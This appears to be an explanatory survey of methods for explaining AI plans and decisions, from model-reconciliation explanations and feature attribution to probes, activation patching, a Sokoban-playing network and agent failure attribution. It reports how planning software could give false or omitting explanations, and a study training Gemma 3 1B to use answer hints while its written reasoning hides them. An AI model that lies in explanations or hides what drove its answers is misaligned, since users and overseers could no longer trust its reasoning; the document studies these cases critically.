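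In their example, a robot in a disaster-damaged building reports to a commander outside who has an old map. The robot's software is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, such as whether one corridor is passable and whether the robot can use its hands. Each belief may be present or absent, so the commander could have any of 2⁴ = 16 models of the task. An explanation that works for one model might not work for the others, so the researchers look for a single set of corrections, called a conformant explanation, that works for all 16.

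The software needs to check only two models. The most permissive model includes every uncertain effect that might help and no uncertain preconditions, while the strictest includes every uncertain precondition and none of those effects. If the robot can execute the plan in the strictest model, it can do so in all of them. If no other plan has a lower cost in the most permissive model, none does in any of them. In a test with 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for searching each model separately.

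A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. To avoid this, the software can first ask a question, such as whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed, and explain only if the answer makes it necessary. This can shorten the explanation because the answer sometimes shows that the user's remaining mistakes don't affect the plan, and the software then leaves them uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that one could call this lying by omission.

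*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assigns probabilities to the user's beliefs and finds explanations using the relation between conflicts and correction sets described above for goals. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic in assistive robotics to expect the user's model to be known, and uses a language model to predict how it differs from the robot's.

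The assumption about the user's reasoning is harder to defend. In the Fetch example, anyone can see that four actions are now the minimum, but in a large task the user would have to solve a difficult planning problem to appreciate the explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a looser test that accepts a plan if its cost in the user's model is within some margin of the lowest possible. Sarwar doubts that explanations need optimal plans and notes that optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable.

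### Users who know less detail

A user's model of a task may also be less detailed than the planner's. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats the user's model as a simplified version of the planner's, with some facts missing. The software has no list of the missing facts, but it can use the user's question as a clue.

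Suppose a rover returns to its base station to recharge before it drives to a rock and takes a sample. The user asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock, which they would only ask if the direct route worked in their model of the task. The software therefore considers every simplified version of the task in which the direct route works, and focuses on the simplest of these. An explanation that rules out the direct route in the simplest versions also rules it out in the more detailed ones, because adding details can only remove plans. Here the software only needs to say that sampling a rock requires the battery to be above 75 per cent. It can leave out the rover's storage and the lower battery thresholds for other actions.

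If the user suggests several alternatives, finding the smallest explanation that refutes them all is NP-complete. A greedy method instead picks, at each step, the fact that refutes the most remaining alternatives for the fewest changes to the user's model. On rover problems with four alternatives, the greedy method took an average of 49 seconds and produced explanations with 11.4 changes. Finding the smallest explanation took 204 seconds and gave 10.9 changes. A full account of the missing facts would have needed about 193.

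This method requires less of users, who only have to see why their own suggestion fails. But it applies to fewer questions than the original method, because it assumes that the user's model is incomplete rather than wrong, and its explanation must show that the alternative is impossible. It couldn't help the dispatcher, whose route over the bridge works but is slower.

This approach does suit the case that gave Krarup and colleagues trouble, where the user's constraint leaves the planner with no plan. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) imagine a user who wants one taxi for herself and three friends and learns that she needs two. Their software first finds the simplest version of the task in which the request is impossible. It then takes a slightly simpler version, in which the request is still possible, and works out which subgoals every plan in that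 version must achieve. Finally, it tests these subgoals in order in the more detailed version and reports the first that can't be achieved.

In the taxi example, a plan for one taxi requires it to hold three passengers at some point, but a new city regulation allows only two. The explanation includes both the subgoal and the regulation, so the user learns what is impossible and which of her beliefs was out of date. She would learn neither from a bare proof that no plan exists. In tests on five standard domains, the average time ranged from under a second to six minutes, and explanations were hardly any longer when the software didn't know the user's model. These methods are for classical tasks, and in 2025 *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* still described explaining unsolvability as a largely open problem.

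### Choosing the plan the user expects

Another way to avoid puzzling people is to do what they expect. Researchers call a plan explicable if it is optimal, or close to it, in the user's model. It still has to work in the planner's model, but it may cost more there than the best plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine this with model reconciliation. Their software chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E together, so that π is optimal in the corrected user's model and

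|E| + α × (c(π, M_P) − c*(M_P))

is as small as possible. |E| is the number of corrections, and the difference in brackets is the extra cost of not following the best plan. The designer sets α, which determines how many corrections are worth making to save one unit of cost.

For the dispatcher who believes the bridge takes 9 minutes, the software has two reasonable options. It can send the van by the ring road and correct the dispatcher's figure for the bridge, which scores 1 if we count this as one correction. Or it can send the van over the bridge without explanation, which takes three extra minutes and scores 3α. If α is below ⅓, the software chooses the bridge.

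Sometimes the expected plan is impossible, and even the closest substitute needs some explanation. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot must take a photo in a damaged building, and rubble blocks the route its supervisor expects. The route that takes the least work goes through passages that opened when walls collapsed, and justifying it requires three corrections to the supervisor's map. With a low α, the robot clears another corridor of rubble and drives down it, which takes much more work but requires only one correction.

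On the maps used in a study with people, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that fully matched the user's expectations cost 16 and needed none. Nearly tripling the cost to avoid two or three sentences of explanation doesn't seem worthwhile unless communication is very limited, as it may be with a rover on Mars.

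Following the plan the user expects also leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. The dispatcher who sees the van take the bridge expects the parcel to arrive after 13 minutes, but it arrives after 18. The software then has to explain the delay, and the delivery has taken three minutes longer than necessary.

### False explanations

All these methods allow only corrections that move the user's model towards the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in their original paper that, without this rule, the same search could produce explanations that the planner's model contradicts. If the software falsely told the dispatcher that the bridge was closed, the ring road plan would become optimal in the dispatcher's model, so the explanation would count as complete. It would also be as short as the true explanation.

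A false explanation can even be shorter than the true one. In an example from Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a supervisor asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and wonders why it is taking a roundabout route. The true explanation requires two corrections, because there is rubble in two places. A lie requires only one, either that the door on the direct route doesn't exist or that rubble has blocked it. The supervisor couldn't think of a better route after either lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that, once false corrections are allowed, the plan doesn't have to be optimal in the planner's model either, and the software could use the same process to justify a bad plan.

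A plan that matches people's expectations can deceive them even when no one states anything false. The supervisor might accept the direct route to the pool as the best way to get the photograph, when the robot has a different goal for which that route is also best.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that such lies don't arise by accident, because someone has to program the software to look for them. The exception is omission, which is built into minimal explanations. For example, the one-line explanation of Fetch's plan leaves the user unaware that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also think deception is hard to justify, even for a good purpose, when people work with a machine repeatedly, because they may stop trusting it after discovering one lie.

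The rule that corrections must move the user's model towards the planner's prevents the software from contradicting its own model, but that model may be wrong. If the ring road is dug up and only the dispatcher knows this, the method treats the dispatcher's knowledge as an error and reports that the road is open. This is still better than only comparing 15 minutes with 18, because it identifies the disputed fact and the dispatcher can object to it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the user replying with corrections to the planner's model, but their method covers only corrections to the user's model.

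## Explaining a decision from the inside of a neural network

Comparing plans and correcting the user's model both assume that the agent used the task model to choose its action. Suppose a network picks the van's route directly, after training on several thousand past trips. It picks the ring road, which saves three minutes according to the task model. But perhaps the drivers on those trips liked the ring road because it passes a petrol station, and the network has learned to copy them. The comparison of 15 minutes with 18 would then match the network's choice until the bridge became the faster route.

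In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately created a case like this. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing out plausible reasoning. The model answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without, and its reasoning never mentioned the hints. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a sensible argument for a correct answer.

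The argument for looking inside the network rests on cases like these. When learned weights produced the behaviour, a faithful explanation has to describe what those weights did with the input. A rationale built on an outside model describes a different process, which may give the same results. Testing more outputs doesn't solve this problem, because two different processes can agree on every input. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition gives the same answers as one that uses long multiplication.

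This argument is convincing for questions about how the network reached its output. But one can often test whether the output depends on a given factor without looking inside the network, as in the test that sets the bridge to 8 minutes. The argument also doesn't show that any particular account of the inside is correct, which researchers have had a lot of trouble establishing.

### Feature attribution

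Feature attribution takes a trained network, one input and a baseline input, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features (here, the individual input variables). Many versions use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. For feature i out of d features, it is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

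N is the set of all features, and v(S) is the network's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. Suppose we switch the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S are switched before i. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the output when i is switched.

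Say the network estimates 11 minutes for the ring road, except during the morning school run in term time, when it estimates 17. With x₁ = 1 for term time and x₂ = 1 for the hour of the school run, f = 11 + 6x₁x₂. Today both are 1. If the baseline is midday in the holidays, where both are 0, switching the first feature changes nothing and switching the second adds 6 minutes, whichever goes first. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 3 minutes. If the baseline is midday in term time, the hour gets 6 and term time gets 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a similar product to show that both results are valid, because they come from different comparisons. The baseline works like the foil in a contrastive question, except that the person asking rarely sees it.

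With the second baseline, the date gets no credit, although changing it to a holiday would cut the estimate by six minutes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure is general. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline, and which treat features separately when they don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, meet both conditions. For moderately complex networks, someone who sees only these attributions cannot in general tell, better than by guessing, whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that feature at all.

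Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew such a conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They recommend changing the feature and running the network many times, which is the same kind of outside test as changing the bridge's travel time. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

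It is also easy to mistake an attribution for a fact about the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise glucose. Shapley values calculated from the data give carbohydrates a negative weight, as though a large breakfast protected against the disease. The weight is negative because a large breakfast can explain a high reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of diabetes. The corrected values give carbohydrates no importance, but calculating them requires a causal diagram, which data alone generally can't supply. A network that predicted diabetes well would still lower its estimate if a patient with a high reading had eaten a large breakfast, so the negative weight can describe the network correctly even though the breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes.

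Whether attribution shows cause or correlation depends on the method. If a method swaps inputs and reruns the network, its scores reflect real effects on the output, averaged over mixtures of real and baseline values. If it only conditions on the data, as in the diabetes example, its scores reflect correlations. Neither kind of method describes the steps between input and output. One standard requirement is that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. A method that meets this requirement cannot distinguish a network that multiplies by repeated addition from one that uses the multiplication method taught in school.

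### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of a network's input from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while computing an output. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations g, label each input with the property, and train the probe to predict the label from g. A linear probe uses learned weights wₖ to compute a score wₖ · g for each possible label k, then picks the label with the highest score. If it does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. This is a correlation, because the rest of the network may not use the information. A powerful probe might also compute the property itself, so careful researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the raw input.

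Activation patching tests whether components of a network causally affect its output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the method as starting with a pair of inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted". Researchers then repeat the corrupted run with the activations of chosen components copied from the clean run. For the van, the clean input could be the school run in term time and the corrupted one the same hour in the holidays. If copying one component's activations raises the estimate from 11 minutes to 17, that component can transmit the effect of the date. Each component takes a separate run to test, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects first and then patch only the promising candidates.

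*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) overstates what patching can show when it describes it as a way to make "definitive causal claims". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that shows this. In a version for the van, unit c is 1 in term time and 0 in the holidays, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit d adds 12d minutes to the estimate, but it is 0 for every real input. The network actually responds to term time through a third unit.

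Researchers can patch a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of units, instead of a whole unit. If they patch the direction that weights c and d equally, the values of (c, d) in the holiday run change from (0, 0) to (½, ½), and the estimate rises by 12 × ½ = 6 minutes, to 17. The patch causes exactly the expected change, but through a route that the unpatched network never uses. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking units that the network uses, because if two units do the same job, removing either one may change nothing.

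It is unclear how often this matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that the harm depends on the researcher's claim. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers dispute how often patching activates dormant causal routes in practice. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state their assumptions. Researchers who use patching assume that the tested components cover all the causal routes, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the measured output captures the behaviour in question.

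### Features and circuits

Individual units are often poor candidates for patching, because a network can represent more properties than it has units and so has to spread them across overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns the activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations as

ĥ = b + Dz,

where b and D are learned. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and a mostly empty z. Researchers call each entry of z a feature, although it isn't an input variable as in feature attribution, and label it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

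A feature's label is supported only by correlation until someone edits the feature and observes the effect on the output. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so the edit should be h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which changes only the chosen feature. Replacing h with the edited reconstruction would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to capture, mixing the two effects in the output.

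Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that success in one respect often says little about another. In an artificial test with 128 known features, one common method recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. Some measures of interpretability give similar scores to features from a trained network and from one with random weights. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, a simple direction in the original activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent in autoencoder features scored 42.3. (The two edits used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.)

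For explaining decisions there is a more basic problem, which *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out: autoencoders compress activations and don't model what a part of the network does with them. A transcoder learns to predict a component's output from its input, using sparse features in between. If researchers substitute transcoders for all the components of one type, they get a "replacement model" in which they can follow one feature's influence on another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the link from feature s to feature t as

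A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. Researchers remove the weak links and interpret the remaining graph. Its main pathways form a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation.

The graph describes causes within the replacement model for one prompt, and is a hypothesis about the original network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how wrong such a hypothesis can be. The researchers built a toy network by hand to compute "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". Its first layer checks the two pairs, and its second layer combines the results. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder, a recent type of transcoder in which a feature can write directly to all later layers.

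The transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly for all 16 possible inputs. But when the pressure to be sparse was strong enough, it had no active features in the second layer and became a lookup table, with eight features that mapped the inputs straight to the results. Anyone who read this circuit would conclude that the second layer computed nothing of its own, but the real network fails when that layer's single neuron is removed. The training penalty encourages this because it increases with each active feature, but barely increases when an already active feature writes to one more layer.

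We look inside a network because outside rationales can fit its behaviour but miss the cause, and here a model of the network's internals has the same fault. There are signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that write to only one layer showed no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2. Crosscoders, a related method, also aim to find features that several layers share, but *fmxcoders* reports that on average only one or two layers drive each feature that crosscoders learn.

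### A network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have got much further with a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has about 1.29 million weights, arranged in three layers that run three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, with one value per channel for every square of the grid. This memory carries over from move to move. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game's rules.

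The network solves more levels when given extra computing time before its first move, which suggests planning. But good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the network. They chose two concepts a plan might use: for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Linear probes with only 160 weights predicted both far better than probes given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate with extra computing time.

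To test whether the represented route affects the network's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations so that the network would represent the long route. For the player's own route, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. For a box's route, it worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

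Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard levels that nobody had designed for the experiment. They say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read its future actions from its activations, and if changing the activations changes the actions accordingly. Their probe for box movements was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. To intervene, they raised the score of a probe with weights p to a chosen level α while changing the activations as little as possible:

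h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

The results for four probes are below. F1 is a measure of predictive accuracy, and the other columns give the percentage of interventions that changed the action as intended. In the best case, an intervention counts as a success if any of the possible alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
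| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box the player will push | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The third row shows why prediction isn't enough. The probe predicts fairly well which box comes next, but changing its answer rarely changes what the player does. But a low score doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because each edit leaves in place contradictory information about other squares. The best-case column also favors the probes, which the researchers justify by noting that many failed edits would have pushed a box into a position where it was stuck.

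### Path channels and plan-extension kernels

These studies showed that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 memory channels by hand and found that they could read the plan without probes. They classed 59 as path channels. Most of these stand for one direction, so a high value at a square means that a box (or the player) there will move that way. The plan develops through the network's kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

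1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels pass these back along the path, which erases it and lets an alternative develop.
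4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers tested each part of this account. Wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, whereas wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels changed the player's action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. For the player's own movements, the success rate was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

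To test how the network abandons bad paths, researchers changed the negative values at obstacles to positive ones. This stopped the network from erasing the path in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent in the channels for the next few moves, where the network also uses negative values for other purposes.

Their account also led to a repair. The network trained on 10 × 10 grids and fails on some much larger ones, because the plan fades as it gets longer. Strengthening the kernels that maintain it by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve one level at sizes up to 40 × 40. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that setting.)

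One experiment is especially good evidence for the internal view. The player loses 0.1 points with each move, so someone with a model of the task would say that the network takes the shorter of two routes because it loses fewer points that way. That explanation usually predicts the route correctly. Taufeeque and colleagues then started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it took the shorter.

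The network's choice depends on which route connects first and most strongly. Shorter routes normally win because paths grow at a limited speed, but the path channels don't record length. An explanation based on path cost therefore fits the behaviour but misidentifies its cause. However, the researchers had to write the unfinished routes into the network's memory to show this, and in ordinary play the two explanations would seldom predict different choices.

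### How far internal accounts reach

Critics often complain that such explanations cover only one forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. That is true of attribution graphs, each of which holds for only one prompt. It is less true of the Sokoban account, because the kernels are the same for every level and the memory carries a plan through dozens of moves. But even a perfect account of the weights leaves out what happens between passes, such as the traffic service's report that the ring road is closed.

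Another objection is that researchers choose the concepts. Bush and colleagues picked theirs because Sokoban's rules work square by square. A probe can output only the labels it was trained on, so if the network used a different concept, the probe might have detected only a correlate of that concept. The comparison with random vectors partly answers this objection, since it shows that the chosen concepts have an effect that arbitrary ones lack.

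Inspecting every channel goes further because it starts from the network rather than from a list of concepts. The labels still come from people, and 21 of the 96 channels never received a clear one. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from simple facts about the level. With facts about the current board alone, the correlation was below 20 per cent for every channel. When they added the future moves, it averaged 66.4 per cent for the box channels. Using an automatic method, they also found similar channels and kernels in four more separately trained networks. All the labels refer to boxes, targets and directions, so the researchers needed to know the rules of the game to describe what the network was doing. That doesn't make the account unfaithful, because they tested the labels by intervening on the network.

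The objection about size is the hardest to answer. The Sokoban network is tiny compared with a modern language model, yet the account of it is still incomplete. It can't explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a small language model in which researchers can check circuits against the ground truth, but concedes that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of that size.

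Defenders can reply that explaining one decision doesn't require understanding the whole network. The trip to the clinic might depend on a few components, and patching can test whether it does. This works if the components left out of the explanation made no difference, which is one of the assumptions that *Position* asks researchers to state. Researchers could check this assumption in the toy network by removing a neuron, because they had built the circuit themselves. In chess networks and language models, researchers have so far explained particular mechanisms but not the whole algorithm.

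## Explaining an agent from the record of its steps

Someone who wants to know why the van's agent switched to the bridge has to read the trace, because only the trace records the road closure. Researchers who work from traces argue that, when an agent acts over many steps, the thing to explain is the whole run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

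where sₜ is the agent's state at step t, aₜ its action (often a call to a tool) and oₜ what it observes in return. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. An agent can take fifty reasonable-looking steps and still fail because of a wrong date it noted at step 3.

### From a log to a diagnosis

Suppose the agent takes the bridge but then sends the clinic an arrival time based on the ring road. A trace-based diagnosis would go roughly like this:

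1. Software records the trace: reasoning text, tool calls, results and state changes.
2. Researchers write a rubric, which is a list of rules that a good run should follow. One rule might be that the agent's picture of the situation stays consistent with the results from its tools.
3. A judge, usually another language model, reads the log and marks each rule as kept or broken. It doesn't learn whether the run succeeded, since it might otherwise find faults in any run it knew had failed. Here it should notice that the arrival time ignores the closure.
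4. The judge or a person looks for the first decisive error.
5. If possible, researchers restore the situation just before that error, change the step, and let the agent continue.

The reasoning text in the log may not match what caused the agent's actions, so Chaduvula and colleagues advise checking it against the tool calls and results.

### Job postings, airline bookings and web searches

Chaduvula and colleagues compared this approach with feature attribution. They trained two classifiers to tell IT jobs from other jobs in online postings, and explained the predictions with SHAP and a similar method, LIME. They measured how well the features kept their ranking when the input changed slightly. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

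For the traces, they used 50 tasks from TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent handles customers' requests through an airline's booking software, and 33 from AssistantBench, in which an agent looks for information on the web. The airline agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and the web agent on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 judged every trace on six rubrics. These are the airline results, in per cent:

| Rubric | Failed runs with a violation | Successful runs with a violation | Success rate with a violation | Success rate without |
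|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 63.2 | 41.9 | 52.0 | 72.0 |
| Error awareness and recovery | 68.4 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| State tracking consistency | 52.6 | 19.4 | 37.5 | 73.5 |
| Tool correctness | 31.6 | 45.2 | 70.0 | 56.7 |
| Tool choice accuracy | 26.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Plan adherence | 21.1 | 12.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

State tracking stands out because the agent succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time when the judge flagged it as inconsistent, compared with 73.5 per cent otherwise. The paper's headline figure of a 49 per cent reduction is the relative fall. Chaduvula and colleagues describe failures in which the agent's version of the booking gradually diverges from the real one until a late tool call does irreversible damage. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents that attempt complicated operations make more small, recoverable errors.

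To combine the two approaches, they reduced each airline run to its six yes-or-no labels, trained a logistic regression to predict success from these labels, and calculated SHAP values for the model. Intent alignment had the most influence on the predictions, followed by state tracking and tool correctness. They concluded that attribution can summarise what tends to accompany failure across many runs, but that finding where a particular run failed requires the trace.

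### What the comparison leaves open

That conclusion may be right, but the experiment could hardly have contradicted it. The SHAP values explain the logistic regression, not the network that chose the agent's actions. The regression received six labels per run and nothing about the order of events, so no attribution method could have used them to identify a step. Chaduvula and colleagues didn't test probes, patching or any other method for looking inside the agent's network, and they say that doing so was not their aim.

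The test of the traces was also lenient. The researchers did not check the judge's diagnoses against an independent record of where each run had gone wrong. They also did not report whether the judge would give the same labels twice, so there is no figure for the traces comparable to the 0.86.

The numbers are also inconsistent. The results table lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but the rubric percentages fit only 31 and 19, with the judge flagging state tracking in 10 of the 19 failed runs and 6 of the 31 successful ones. The finding probably still holds. Even if the three disputed successes were failures and all came from the unflagged runs, the success rate would be 37.5 per cent for flagged runs and 64.7 per cent for unflagged ones. But only 16 runs were flagged, and Fisher's exact test on the rubric counts gives p ≈ 0.03, which is weak evidence when this rubric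 is the most striking of six. The gap also doesn't show that poor tracking caused the failures, since a difficult request could make an agent both lose track and fail.

Only two of the 33 runs on the web tasks succeeded, so these tasks support almost no conclusions. Chaduvula and colleagues call wrong tool choice a hard blocker on them because the judge flagged it in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. But two runs picked at random from the 33 would both lack that flag 29 per cent of the time. The judge also flagged both successful runs for departing from the user's intent, so similar reasoning would lead to the implausible conclusion that an agent must do this to succeed.

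Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, supply part of the missing comparison. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations are open to inspection, on TAU-bench's airline and retail tasks. From successful runs alone, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation just before the agent acts. They then scored each step of a new run by its distance from normal,

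zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where hₜ holds the step's d activations, and gave the run the score of its most unusual step. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 79 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A comparison of the transcripts' text managed 55 per cent. Simply counting steps did quite well overall (72 per cent), but only 59 per cent on the retail tasks, where the activations still managed 79. A language-model judge, Mistral 24B, called 99 per cent of the runs failures. A stronger judge might do better, and a high score shows only that something is unusual, not what. Still, it is hard to maintain after this that the inside of the network has nothing to offer on failures over many steps.

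### Which step went wrong

Failure attribution (distinct from feature attribution) is the attempt to identify the step responsible for a failure or, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that one agent's mistake can spread through several rounds of messages until its origin is hard to see.

It isn't obvious what "responsible" means even with one agent. Suppose the van's agent misreads a label at step 2, loads the wrong parcel at step 4, and stops to refuel at step 7, after which it no longer has time to go back before the clinic closes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the earliest decisive error that nobody repairs, which is step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails:

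t* = min {t : every continuation from step t fails}.

That is step 7, although refuelling was harmless in itself.

Current accuracy in attributing failures is modest. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models on the Who&When benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5, which has since been superseded, named the right step in 50.8 per cent of short runs, which average 9 steps, and 35.7 per cent of longer runs, which average 29. It named the right agent in 66.7 per cent of the short runs and 82.1 per cent of the longer ones. The percentages for the longer runs imply a test set of only 28 runs, so small differences between models on that set mean little.

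LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistakes a nightly price for the price of two nights, and the error remains after repeated checks, even though the agent corrects another part of the budget. With the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, the best of five existing methods found the exact step where the error began in 13.2 per cent of runs. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 24.1 per cent by retrieving suspicious steps and comparing them with earlier instructions to see whether the error was already there.

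People find this difficult too. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of cases, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent. Experts settled the disagreements before scoring, but a method that misses the official step may still have found one that a careful person would choose.

### High scores without a diagnosis

Some methods score well without explaining what went wrong in the run. In three groups of TAU-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Most of those agents had given up while the task was still possible, so no step had ruined the run, and by convention the label marked the step where the agent gave up. Of 596 failures by one model, only 66 (11.1 per cent) had a step that provably made the goal impossible to reach. On failures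 of that kind, naming the last step did little better than chance.

Artificial failures contain other clues to which step is faulty. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple word-based classifier that saw only one step at a time, so it couldn't compare steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95 per cent of another's. GPT-4.1, which saw whole runs, found it in 58.8 per cent of the first agent's runs.

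In that agent's logs, the reasoning text also stops right after the injected error. Xu and Gao trained models on the labels. These models scored almost 100 per cent, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points. But such training can still help. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on labels from replayed runs and injected faults, and the model outperformed much larger ones on Who&When, where the failures arose naturally.

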